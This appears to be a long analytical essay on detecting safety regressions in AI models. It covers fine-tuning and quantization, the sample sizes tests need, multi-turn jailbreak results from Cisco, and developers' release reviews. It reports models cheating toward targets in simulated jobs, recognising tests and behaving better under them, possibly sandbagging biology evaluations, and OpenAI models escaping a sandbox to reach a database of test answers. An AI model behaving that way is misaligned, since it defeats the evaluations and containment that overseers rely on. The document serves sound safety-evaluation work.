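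The researchers also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful answers rose far less, and after one pass through one of the collections they fell. So the damage seems to come mostly from new content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, which gives developers some basis for predicting which training runs are risky.

These rates probably overstate the danger of a large developer's own updates. Fraser and colleagues deliberately used data with no safety-related questions, whereas a company updating its main chatbot can include examples of refusals and check during training that the model still refuses. Their results apply more directly to a customer who fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose and assumes the model will keep refusing as before.

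A model's narrow purpose can itself be safety-critical, as in medicine. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, including how it handled contradictory information and whether it treated demographic groups alike. This result is striking, but it comes from a single pair of models.

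### Storing weights at lower precision

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on less hardware. In a typical 4-bit version, each weight takes one of only sixteen values. Developers don't intend this to change what the model will agree to do. OpenAI's allowance for such versions of its less capable models is sensible for capabilities, because lower precision seldom improves them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to refusals.

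*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six open models, none much larger than seven billion weights, with less compressed versions of the same models. In nine of the 45, the usual measures of answer quality improved or stayed within two points of the less compressed version, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a one-billion-weight Llama model lost 68 points of refusal while its main quality score rose by more than eight, so a company that checked only quality would have approved it.

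Seven of the nine dangerous versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit compression, though only 11 of the 45 versions used either. In the 22 versions with the mildest compression, no refusal rate moved by more than three points, according to the study's main judge, another language model. Given these results, a developer could reasonably test AWQ and GPTQ versions thoroughly and the mildly compressed ones lightly.

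Kadadekar also tried a light screening test for finding the dangerous versions. It checks how varied the openings of a model's refusals are, because versions that had lost many refusals also began the remaining ones in more varied ways. The screen flagged all nine dangerous versions, plus one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45. This is weaker evidence than it looks that developers can tell in advance which changes are risky, since Kadadekar designed the screen on the same 45 versions. A developer would also have to run each new version on harmful requests to use the screen, so it is itself a test on every change, used to decide which changes get a heavier one.

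Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, set out the main tests in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. The study used three models of three to four billion weights:

| Model | Test | Original | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 400 jailbreak prompts | Complied with 45.0% | Complied with 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 562 harmful requests, with the start of a compliant answer already written | Continued into harmful content in 18.0% | Continued in 24.2% |
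| Qwen3-4B | Both of these tests | | No significant change |

The same kind of compression made the Llama model more cautious, made another model easier to push into harmful behaviour, and had no clear effect on a third. The Llama model also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so its added caution was not purely an improvement.

Kaya then tested whether the size of the change explained these effects by replacing the actual rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same overall size. Individual versions moved by up to several points in either direction, but the average barely moved. When Kaya scaled the actual errors up or down, or reversed them, the model's behaviour changed roughly in proportion. The specific pattern of errors therefore mattered, not only their size. With half the actual error, the Llama model's jailbreak compliance fell by 5.8 points,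 while its score on a standard measure of language ability barely moved. This is a problem for any trigger that measures how large a change is.

The study also shows that changed answers can be misleading. The judge gave an 8-bit version, which is much closer to the original, a different label on 3% to 10% of requests, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions, and no overall rate moved significantly. A drift measure like the one in *RADE* would have registered roughly 0.03 to 0.10 for a change with no detectable net effect.

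Other results are less settled. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 300 requests from each of several benchmarks to Qwen3-4B and compressed versions of it. In one 4-bit version, compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference of 13 answers that could easily be chance. A version made with AWQ complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. Kaya found no significant shift in a related Qwen3-4B model compressed with different software.

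The 4-bit version of a smaller Qwen model appeared to comply with 78% of harmful requests, up from 57%, but 42% of its answers were incoherent. An automatic judge might have counted some of these incoherent answers as compliance.

All these models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and large models may tolerate rounding better.

### Prompt edits

A prompt written to improve refusals can have a large effect on them. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tests a system prompt that tells a model how to refuse in a psychologically informed way. With no other change, compliance with harmful requests fell from 59.3% to 46.2% when they used a logical appeal, and from 45.2% to 35.0% when they cited evidence. An edit about the length of answers would presumably have a smaller effect, because it is not meant to change refusals.

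There is a little evidence on edits with a different aim. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic system that proposed changes to the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested each one before accepting it. Over seven rounds, the system accepted two of eight versions and rejected five, and an interruption stopped the remaining one. Both accepted edits were meant to stop the model refusing harmless tasks. Two rejected edits would have raised the share of unsafe answers to 2.2% and 3.3%, which is two or three answers in a test set of about 90 requests.

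The same system rejected five other proposals before testing them, four because they contained wording that would have weakened safety. It also rejected one harmless edit by mistake. A platform error had removed a request from the new version's results, and the program scored one unsafe answer in 89 as worse than one in 90. The example is small and a machine wrote the edits, but both the correct rejections and the false alarm resemble what a server that tested every prompt edit would produce.

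Context can matter even more than wording. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts models in simulated jobs where they can reach a performance target by cheating. In two of the scenarios, a model had to analyse experimental data and report whether the results met a statistical standard. The 12 models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The scenarios differed in some other details, so the purpose may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that tested only the grant version would have greatly underestimated how often its model could misbehave on a similar task.

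### Regressions in ordinary updates

The experiments show that small changes can cause safety regressions, but not how often they do, because researchers tend to study changes they already suspect of causing them. To estimate a rate, someone would have to take a developer's ordinary updates, regardless of how they turned out, and measure safety before and after each one. No published study appears to have done this.

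The same benchmark of simulated jobs comes closest to measuring how often small changes alter a model's behaviour. It compares nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios, and each model was tested on two versions of most scenarios.

| Model family | Older version misbehaved | Newer version misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
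| Qwen, small (3 to 3.6) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 (0905 to 2.6) | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM (4.6 to 5.1) | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Minimax M (2 to 2.7) | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large (3 to 3.6) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 to 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Misbehaviour rose in four families and fell in five. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were too large to attribute to chance, though misconduct by the newer GLM, Minimax and Gemini models was clearly less severe on average. Two of nine successors were therefore clearly worse on this measure, a high proportion for products whose makers were presumably trying to improve them. OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than before suggests that such regressions have continued. But these are new versions, which most developers would test fully under their existing policies. These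 results provide little evidence about the effects of editing a prompt or a filter.

Other comparisons between versions have mixed results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases and finds that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests 72 models and finds a fairly strong tendency for newer ones to commit fewer violations, though the trend was uneven in the Gemini and Qwen families.

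*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers the best evidence that testing less often might be safe. On prompts about demographic groups, models behaved much more like others in their family than like models from other families, even across several generations. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes that one snapshot of a model represents its family reasonably well. That seems right for this subject, but GPT-4o would also have looked stable on a test of toxic language while it was becoming more sycophantic.

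A stable average can also hide individual failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that even when an update raised average accuracy on tests such as mathematics and coding, the new model got some questions wrong that the older model had got right. None of the warning signs it tried, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which questions these would be. The paper leaves system prompt changes to future work.

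The nearest thing to a sample of prompt changes comes from journalism. According to The Decoder, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under each of several system prompts that xAI had used at various times. Grok's answers shifted as the prompts changed. The reporters measured political slant, not safety, and they chose a company whose prompts were already notorious. But the method takes little effort and would work equally well with requests about weapons or self-harm, wherever a developer publishes its old prompts.

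Developers could use their own records to estimate much better how often small changes alter a model's behaviour. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o, apparently including the one it withdrew, are far too few to give a rate, and an update that weakened a safeguard without anyone noticing would count as a success. It would be more useful to take the last 100 changes of every kind, rebuild the system as it was before and after each one, run the same safety tests on both versions, and publish how many changes made the results worse.

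If none of the 100 changes in that exercise caused a regression, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At Claude Code's pace of fifteen versions in ten days, a 3% rate would mean a regression roughly every three weeks. If the developer did find regressions and nearly all came from edits to prompts and safeguards, it could test those edits every time and other changes less often. The count would include only regressions that the developer's tests could detect.

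## What tests repeated on every change can detect, and what they cost

Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of a certain kind of request, and a prompt edit raises that to 2%. On a test of 100 prompts, the edited version would typically give two harmful answers instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Running this test on every change would not solve the problem, because each run would still use too few prompts.

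### How many prompts a test needs

Before running a test, a developer has to decide how often it will tolerate a false alarm, which means concluding that a version has got worse when it hasn't. It also has to decide how often it wants to catch a real regression of a given size, which statisticians call the test's power. Common choices are 5% for false alarms and 80% for power. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, each version has to answer roughly this many independent prompts:

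$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate when the developer looks only for increases, and 0.842 for 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 1,800.

The release check described earlier sent each of 400 requests five times. Five answers to one request tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to five different requests. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 2,000 answers tell us about as much about requests outside the set as 670 independent answers would.

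Sending both versions the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new version fails on everything the old one failed on, plus another 1% of prompts. The developer then only has to detect the new failures, and about 670 prompts are enough. The reduction is smaller if answers vary from run to run, because some old failures will disappear by chance while others appear.

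Grading errors make a rise in harmful answers harder to detect. Suppose the model that grades the answers misses 20% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A true rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% then looks like a rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, and detecting it takes about 6,200 prompts per version instead of 1,800. Business Standard, summarising research that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, reports that such graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer. If a prompt edit shortens answers, a grader that favours longer ones could report a regression when only the length has changed.

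A model with a perfect test score can still cause harm. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate just under that limit, a million such requests a day would produce nearly 1,000 harmful answers. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers have no reason to send only those.

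### False alarms and unreliable tests

Each test in a safety suite can raise a false alarm. If a suite has 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless change has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of failing at least one.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, so that each has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Stricter tests need more prompts to keep the same power:

| Rise in harmful answers, from 1% to | Prompts per version, one test | Prompts per version, each of 50 tests |
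|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6,100 | 15,300 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,600 |
| 3% | 600 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 220 | 560 |
| 10% | 80 | 190 |

Running 50 tests of 4,600 prompts each takes 230,000 prompts for every version. A developer can reduce this by running all 50 tests with a loose limit, then repeating only the ones that failed, using fresh prompts and a stricter limit. A harmless change then needs about 130,000 prompts on average, with the same overall chances of a false alarm and of catching a doubling.

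Software engineers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, perhaps because they depend on a slow network or on the order in which two programs finish. John Micco reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a test went from passing to failing, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. A Google engineer who saw a new failure therefore had good reason to suspect the test before her own code.

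An engineer who sees a test fail will naturally rerun it and carry on if it passes. That is often sensible in software, where an intermittent failure may not affect customers. But when a language model answers badly in one run out of ten, users will get that bad answer too. Rerunning also weakens the test. If a test has an 80% chance of catching a regression, and the team accepts the change when any of three runs passes, that chance falls to 0.8³, or 51%. The team should instead combine the new answers with the old ones and judge the total against a limit that accounts for testing twice.

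Noisy evaluations are a problem even for companies that test well, as Anthropic found in 2025. Badagi and colleagues account for this noise by treating one passing run as weak evidence and a pattern of high scores over several weeks as strong evidence. This approach is sound for random variation, but even weeks of high scores provide no evidence about how the model handles kinds of requests that the prompts leave out.

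### How a test set wears out

McGregor and Hostetler's warning about overfitting applies to any test set that a developer keeps reusing. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how large a test set must be to stay reliable under repeated use. Their system, ease.ml/ci, automatically tests each new version of a model and warns the team when the test set has been reused too often to trust.

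The calculation starts with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result. If the team will tolerate an error of ε in the measured score, and a probability δ of exceeding that error, the test set needs ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) examples for a single version. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,700 examples.

Now suppose the team wants to test H versions on the same examples. If nobody who builds the model learns the results, the versions can't adapt to the test. The team only has to divide the permitted chance of error among H versions:

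$$n = \frac{\ln(H/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 32 versions this gives about 8,100 examples.

If the developers do learn whether each version passed, their next version can depend on the answer. After one test there are two possible histories, pass and fail, and each may lead to a different next version. After two tests there are four, and after H tests there are 2ᴴ. The team doesn't know which history will occur, so the test set has to be large enough for all of them:

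$$n = \frac{\ln(2^H/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 32 versions, the requirement rises to about 31,500 test examples. In this case, adding 870 examples lets the team test one more version if developers see the results, or twice as many versions if they don't. At the rate Anthropic released Claude Code versions in April 2026, a test set meant for 32 versions would last about three weeks.

These figures describe the worst case, in which the developers' choices exploit everything they learn. Most test sets probably remain reliable for longer. But the second formula assumes that developers learn only "pass" or "fail", so even 31,500 examples would not guarantee the result if they read the failed answers.

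Renggli and colleagues offer a compromise that suits safety tests well. The developer can tell its engineers the results while they stay the same, and replace the test set as soon as one differs. Until then, the engineers can have seen only one sequence of results, so 8,100 examples are enough. Most changes should pass a safety test, so the developer could report every pass and retire the set after the first failure. Engineers could then study the retired prompts closely, but the developer would have to write new ones after every failure, including false alarms.

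Someone also has to label each example with the correct verdict. Renggli and colleagues thought 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 versions reasonable for many teams, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds each. Nobody can judge in two seconds whether an answer about a pathogen reveals too much. At one minute each, 31,500 judgements would take one person about 13 weeks of full-time work. That workload explains much of the appeal of automatic graders, despite their mistakes.

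The paper's most effective way to reduce labelling is to label only the examples on which the old and new versions differ. If they differ on no more than 10%, the team needs about 2,200 new labels per version for an error of one percentage point at 99.99% reliability. This works well for a model that sorts messages into "happy" and "sad", but two versions of a chatbot will word almost every answer differently, so a developer would first need an automatic way to pick out the differences that matter. The outcome types in *RADE* are a partial attempt at this.

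Test sets can also leak into training data, and a later model may then score well because it was trained on the questions. Business Standard says Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. Hiding the scores from engineers does not prevent this leakage.

### Choosing which tests to run

Software companies reduce testing by running only the tests that a change could affect, a practice called regression test selection. In the simplest form, a tool records which files each test uses. When an engineer edits a file, the tool runs the tests that use it and skips the rest. Gligoric, Eloussi and Marinov tried this on 32 open-source projects in *Practical Regression Test Selection with Dynamic File Dependencies* (2015) and cut testing time by 32% on average, or 54% for the longer-running suites.

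Facebook trained a model on its past test results to predict which tests a change would break. In *Predictive Test Selection* (2018), Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues reported that running only the tests the model selected halved the computing cost of testing changes, while catching over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, so the model can leave one out and another will still catch the fault. A safety suite with only one test for each risk lacks this redundancy.

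File dependencies don't help much in choosing which tests to run on a language model, because every answer depends on the weights and the system prompt, so an edit to either could affect every test. There also isn't yet a good substitute for Facebook's predictions. The warning signs in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* did poorly at identifying the questions on which an updated model would go wrong.

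Selective testing works better for changes outside the model. Suppose a developer replaces the classifier that screens requests. The developer can run the old and new classifiers on 100,000 stored requests, find perhaps 600 on which their decisions differ, and send only those to the full system, because the other 99,400 would reach the same model under the same conditions as before. Similarly, after a routing change, only the redirected conversations need a new test. Both kinds of change can remove a safeguard in one step, and they are among the easiest to test selectively.

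### What single prompts miss

A test that can run thousands of times on each change usually consists of separate prompts, each with one answer to grade. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic expresses doubts about relying on such tests. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built", and it says good evals are hard to build.

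Anthropic objects to testing with single prompts because people often get harmful information from a model gradually. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warns that a model may respond well to the first message but inappropriately by the fifth. In one of its examples, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem harmless alone, but together they show that the user is preparing a romance scam.

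Anthropic recommends that a second model play the user and adapt to what the tested model says. A conversation counts as a failure if the tested model responds inappropriately at any point, so the scores are hard to compare with those from single prompts. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing on each turn would fail 1% of single prompts but 4.9% of five-turn conversations. The simulated user's messages also vary between runs, so the developer loses some of the benefit of giving both versions of the model identical prompts.

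Anthropic also objects to scoring models by how often they refuse. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score while failing to direct anyone to help. The company therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. When a server blocks the release of any model that fails a test, engineers will change the model until it passes, so a test that counted only refusals would reward them for making the assistant less useful to people in distress.

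The technology company Cisco published some evidence on single prompts in May 2026. It tested 15 models from five developers with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these results, among others:

| Model | Successful attacks, single prompts | Successful attacks, conversations |
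|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but clearly worse in conversations, so one kind of score is a poor substitute for the other. Nova Micro failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, which suggests that Cisco used different attacks in the two tests. If the conversations had opened with the same prompts and only given the attacker more turns, Nova Micro should have failed at least as often in them. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Cisco also sells products for securing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models alone aren't secure.

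SC Media reports that Cisco wants developers to hold a release for review if resistance to certain high-risk attacks worsens by more than three percentage points. A small test is too noisy for a limit that tight. Suppose one type of attack has 200 prompts and succeeds 30% of the time. If each run drew fresh prompts, an unchanged model would look more than three points worse about a quarter of the time.

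Small changes are harder to detect with conversations because a developer can run fewer of them. Cisco averaged about 97 per model. If each conversation counts once, a test of that size has 80% power to detect a rise from 16% to about 31%. Detecting a rise from 16% to 19% would take about 2,000 conversations with each version. A developer may therefore have to choose between artificial tests that can detect small changes and more realistic ones that can detect only large changes.

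Testing longer chat conversations still doesn't cover every way of using a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes a test in which Anthropic let the model operate ordinary desktop software, and the model did things that it did rarely or never when it only exchanged text. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results there. A text-only suite could have run on every change between the two models without revealing the problem. Even a test in the right environment would have shown no regression, because the older model already had the fault.

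### When a model recognises the test

Developers increasingly find that their models can tell when they are being tested. The clues include implausible data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that seem too convenient. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at high effort. OpenAI then reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

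A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, comparisons between versions can be badly wrong. For example, a model that misbehaves in 2% of real cases, recognises 41% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one would have a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.59 × 2%, or about 1.2%. If the next version misbehaves in 4% of real cases but recognises 70% of tests, its measured rate would be 0.30 × 4%, which is also 1.2%. Using more prompts would not reveal that real misbehaviour had doubled.

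The effect doesn't always run in that direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. What a model thinks a test is for may explain part of the gap. For instance, a model might ignore a warning it thinks is part of a puzzle but respect the same warning in real work. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores generally behaved better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they didn't accurately predict rates of behavior in real use.

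Distortion from models recognising tests should be a smaller problem for many of the changes that a server would test. When a developer replaces a filter or corrects a default setting, the weights stay the same, so the model probably recognises about as many tests as before, and much of the distortion cancels out when the developer compares the two versions. Repeated tests are less informative for new models, which get most of the attention, because a more capable model may spot clues that its predecessor missed.

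Capability tests are also vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A model passes these tests by doing badly, so one that sandbagged would look safer than it was. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. In thezvi, Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the evaluation and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflict, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

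Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool that automatically runs varied conversations to look for bad behaviour, added features meant to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model simulates the tools' replies, and mistakes in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test. When a developer updates its scenarios to keep them realistic, it also has to rerun the previous version of the model on them, because that version's earlier scores came from different scenarios.

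Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, argues that current assessments don't strongly support claims that a clean result is reliable. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it judged that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, a judgment in which it was only "moderately confident". Tests run on every change usually don't need to support a claim that strong.

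### What a weak test can still catch

In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of how well safeguards hold, and comparisons of models under equivalent conditions. A regression test is a comparison, so it can be useful even if its score poorly estimates how often harm occurs in real use, as long as a serious fault changes the score.

Many serious faults would change a safety test's results by a large amount. Suppose a classifier normally lets through 2% of forbidden requests, and an engineer accidentally disconnects it, so that the system answers 60% of them. The developer sends 20 such requests after every change and blocks the release if the system answers three or more. A working system would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and the broken one would almost never pass. The 20 prompts take seconds to run, and the developer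 can keep reusing them for this purpose because nobody tunes a prompt to hide a missing classifier.

The effects of some settings changes are nearly as obvious. When Cisco turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that no public benchmark or model card Cisco reviewed showed this kind of variation. A developer that turned reasoning off could detect the difference with about a dozen conversations in each setting.

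Supporters of testing every change can therefore concede most of the statistical objections, because they need the automatic tests only to stop gross failures that careful people overlook when busy, not to prove that a model is safe. But these small tests can't replace the larger ones. If a model passes all 20 prompts in a test, the result shows only that its failure rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

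Small losses that add up are much easier to detect by comparing the model with an older version than with the previous one. If a harmful-answer rate starts at 1% and each change adds 0.2 percentage points, detecting the first increase would take about 34,000 prompts per version. After ten changes the rate is 3%, and detecting the difference from the original takes 600 prompts per version.

### Time, money and people

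Single-prompt tests cost little to run by the standards of a large developer. A suite of 50 tests with 4,600 prompts each requires 230,000 answers per version. If each answer runs to 500 tokens (the word fragments by which providers price text), the answers cost about $2,900 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens written. A grader that reads 1,000 tokens for each answer at $5 per million would add roughly $1,150. With 1,000 prompts running at a time and 20 seconds for each, the suite finishes in about an hour and a quarter. Testing fifteen versions in ten days would cost about $60,000, a noticeable expense for a small company, and several times more if the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer.

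Tests of longer tasks take more time. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding assistant. Astra triggered roughly half as many high-severity warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol. If each task took ten minutes, running 54,000 of them would take 9,000 hours, or nine hours with 1,000 running in parallel. A developer could do this overnight, but nine hours is too long for an engineer to wait to merge a one-line edit.

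Some automated tests are also dangerous to run. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure how it behaves without them, and a capable model may then act outside the test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan, and it added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. Running such tests on every change would create more opportunities for an accident.

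Human testing can't keep up with frequent changes. Published figures usually give people and hours, not money. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit, so the exercise took up to 512 hours of expert time, not counting preparation or grading. Repeating it for fifteen versions would take up to 7,680 hours.

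Most participants estimated that they couldn't have finished within the limit without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to directly measure uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. The most direct way is to give the model to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare their results. A trial needs about 155 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 10% to 20% with the error rates used above. At 16 hours per person, testing one version of one model takes nearly 5,000 hours of participants' time.

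Automated questions can't yet replace this work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that existing tests of biological risk arguably fail to measure the physical obstacles to making a weapon, and that measuring them probably requires studies of people doing physical work. A model might correctly describe a laboratory procedure to someone who still couldn't carry it out.

Given these costs, a developer could reasonably divide its tests like this:

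| When | What it runs | Which faults it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Fixed checks of filters and permissions; 20 to 200 prompts for each main risk | Disconnected safeguards and large shifts in behaviour |
| Every night | Thousands of prompts for each risk; simulated conversations; replayed real tasks | Rises of a percentage point or two, and faults that build up over several turns |
| Major releases, and changes that add a new power to act | Expert attacks, human uplift trials, capability tests on a version that rarely refuses | Dangerous abilities, and weaknesses that nobody has yet turned into a stored test |

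A nightly run costs the same no matter how many changes the developer made that day. If it fails, the developer can find the change responsible by repeatedly halving the set of changes that could have caused the failure. With eight changes, this takes three more runs, starting with a test of the version after the fourth change.

A nightly test can block a release only if the release is held until the test finishes. If an engineer ships a prompt edit at noon and the test fails at midnight, users have had the fault for twelve hours. The developer could hold ordinary edits until the next morning and release urgent fixes after only the quick tests. A day's delay seems a minor drawback for most edits, though product teams that release several versions a day may disagree.

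## Organisational mechanisms that connect test results to releases

One simple way to tie a release to a test result is to hold an edit overnight until its tests finish. Software companies, regulators and AI developers have devised several others. Most of these mainly increase one of three probabilities: that a test runs on a harmful change (r), that the test detects the fault (d), or that a detected fault blocks the release (a).

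### OpenAI's rules since July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held the test's answers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the public had no access to the versions involved. A rule that applied only at release would therefore not have covered them.

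OpenAI has since announced rules that start much earlier. It says it already follows some of them, while others are guidelines it is still putting into practice.

| Rule | Announced | Status, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training runs and evaluations in which models use tools | August 2026 | In force for its more capable models |
| A safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to public release | November 2026 | In force |
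| An automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | November 2026 | In force |
| A safety case before frontier reinforcement learning continues | September 2026 | Proposed as a requirement; by November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases |
| A written dissent, a veto for each senior reviewer, and an automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert | September 2026 | Guidelines that OpenAI was implementing internally |

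#### Reviews between stages

In a stage review, OpenAI evaluates a model together with its protections and judges whether those protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will get next. Models in research train without live internet access, in sandboxes (closed computing environments) that teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, once a model moves to internal use, employees can give it wider access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour.

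The review raises r for new models, because none should reach employees or customers without an evaluation. Its effect on a depends on who can refuse a release. OpenAI leaves this rather open, saying only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the group make recommendations and the company's leaders take the final decision. The leaders may also adjust OpenAI's requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. They must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

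OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its testing can end in a refusal to release a model. This is a single case, and OpenAI made the decision seven weeks before it described the stage reviews.

#### Safety cases, dissents and vetoes

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet argue for the safety of AI as rigorously as engineers do for aircraft.

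The journalist 卜 describes the full procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes the safety case. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk in a written dissent, and the team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research. Any one of them can stop the run.

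A dissent can raise d, because its writer looks for faults the tests weren't designed to find. Its effect depends largely on who writes it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), found that groups thought of more original solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone was only pretending to. A team leader could also assign the dissent to the colleague least likely to object.

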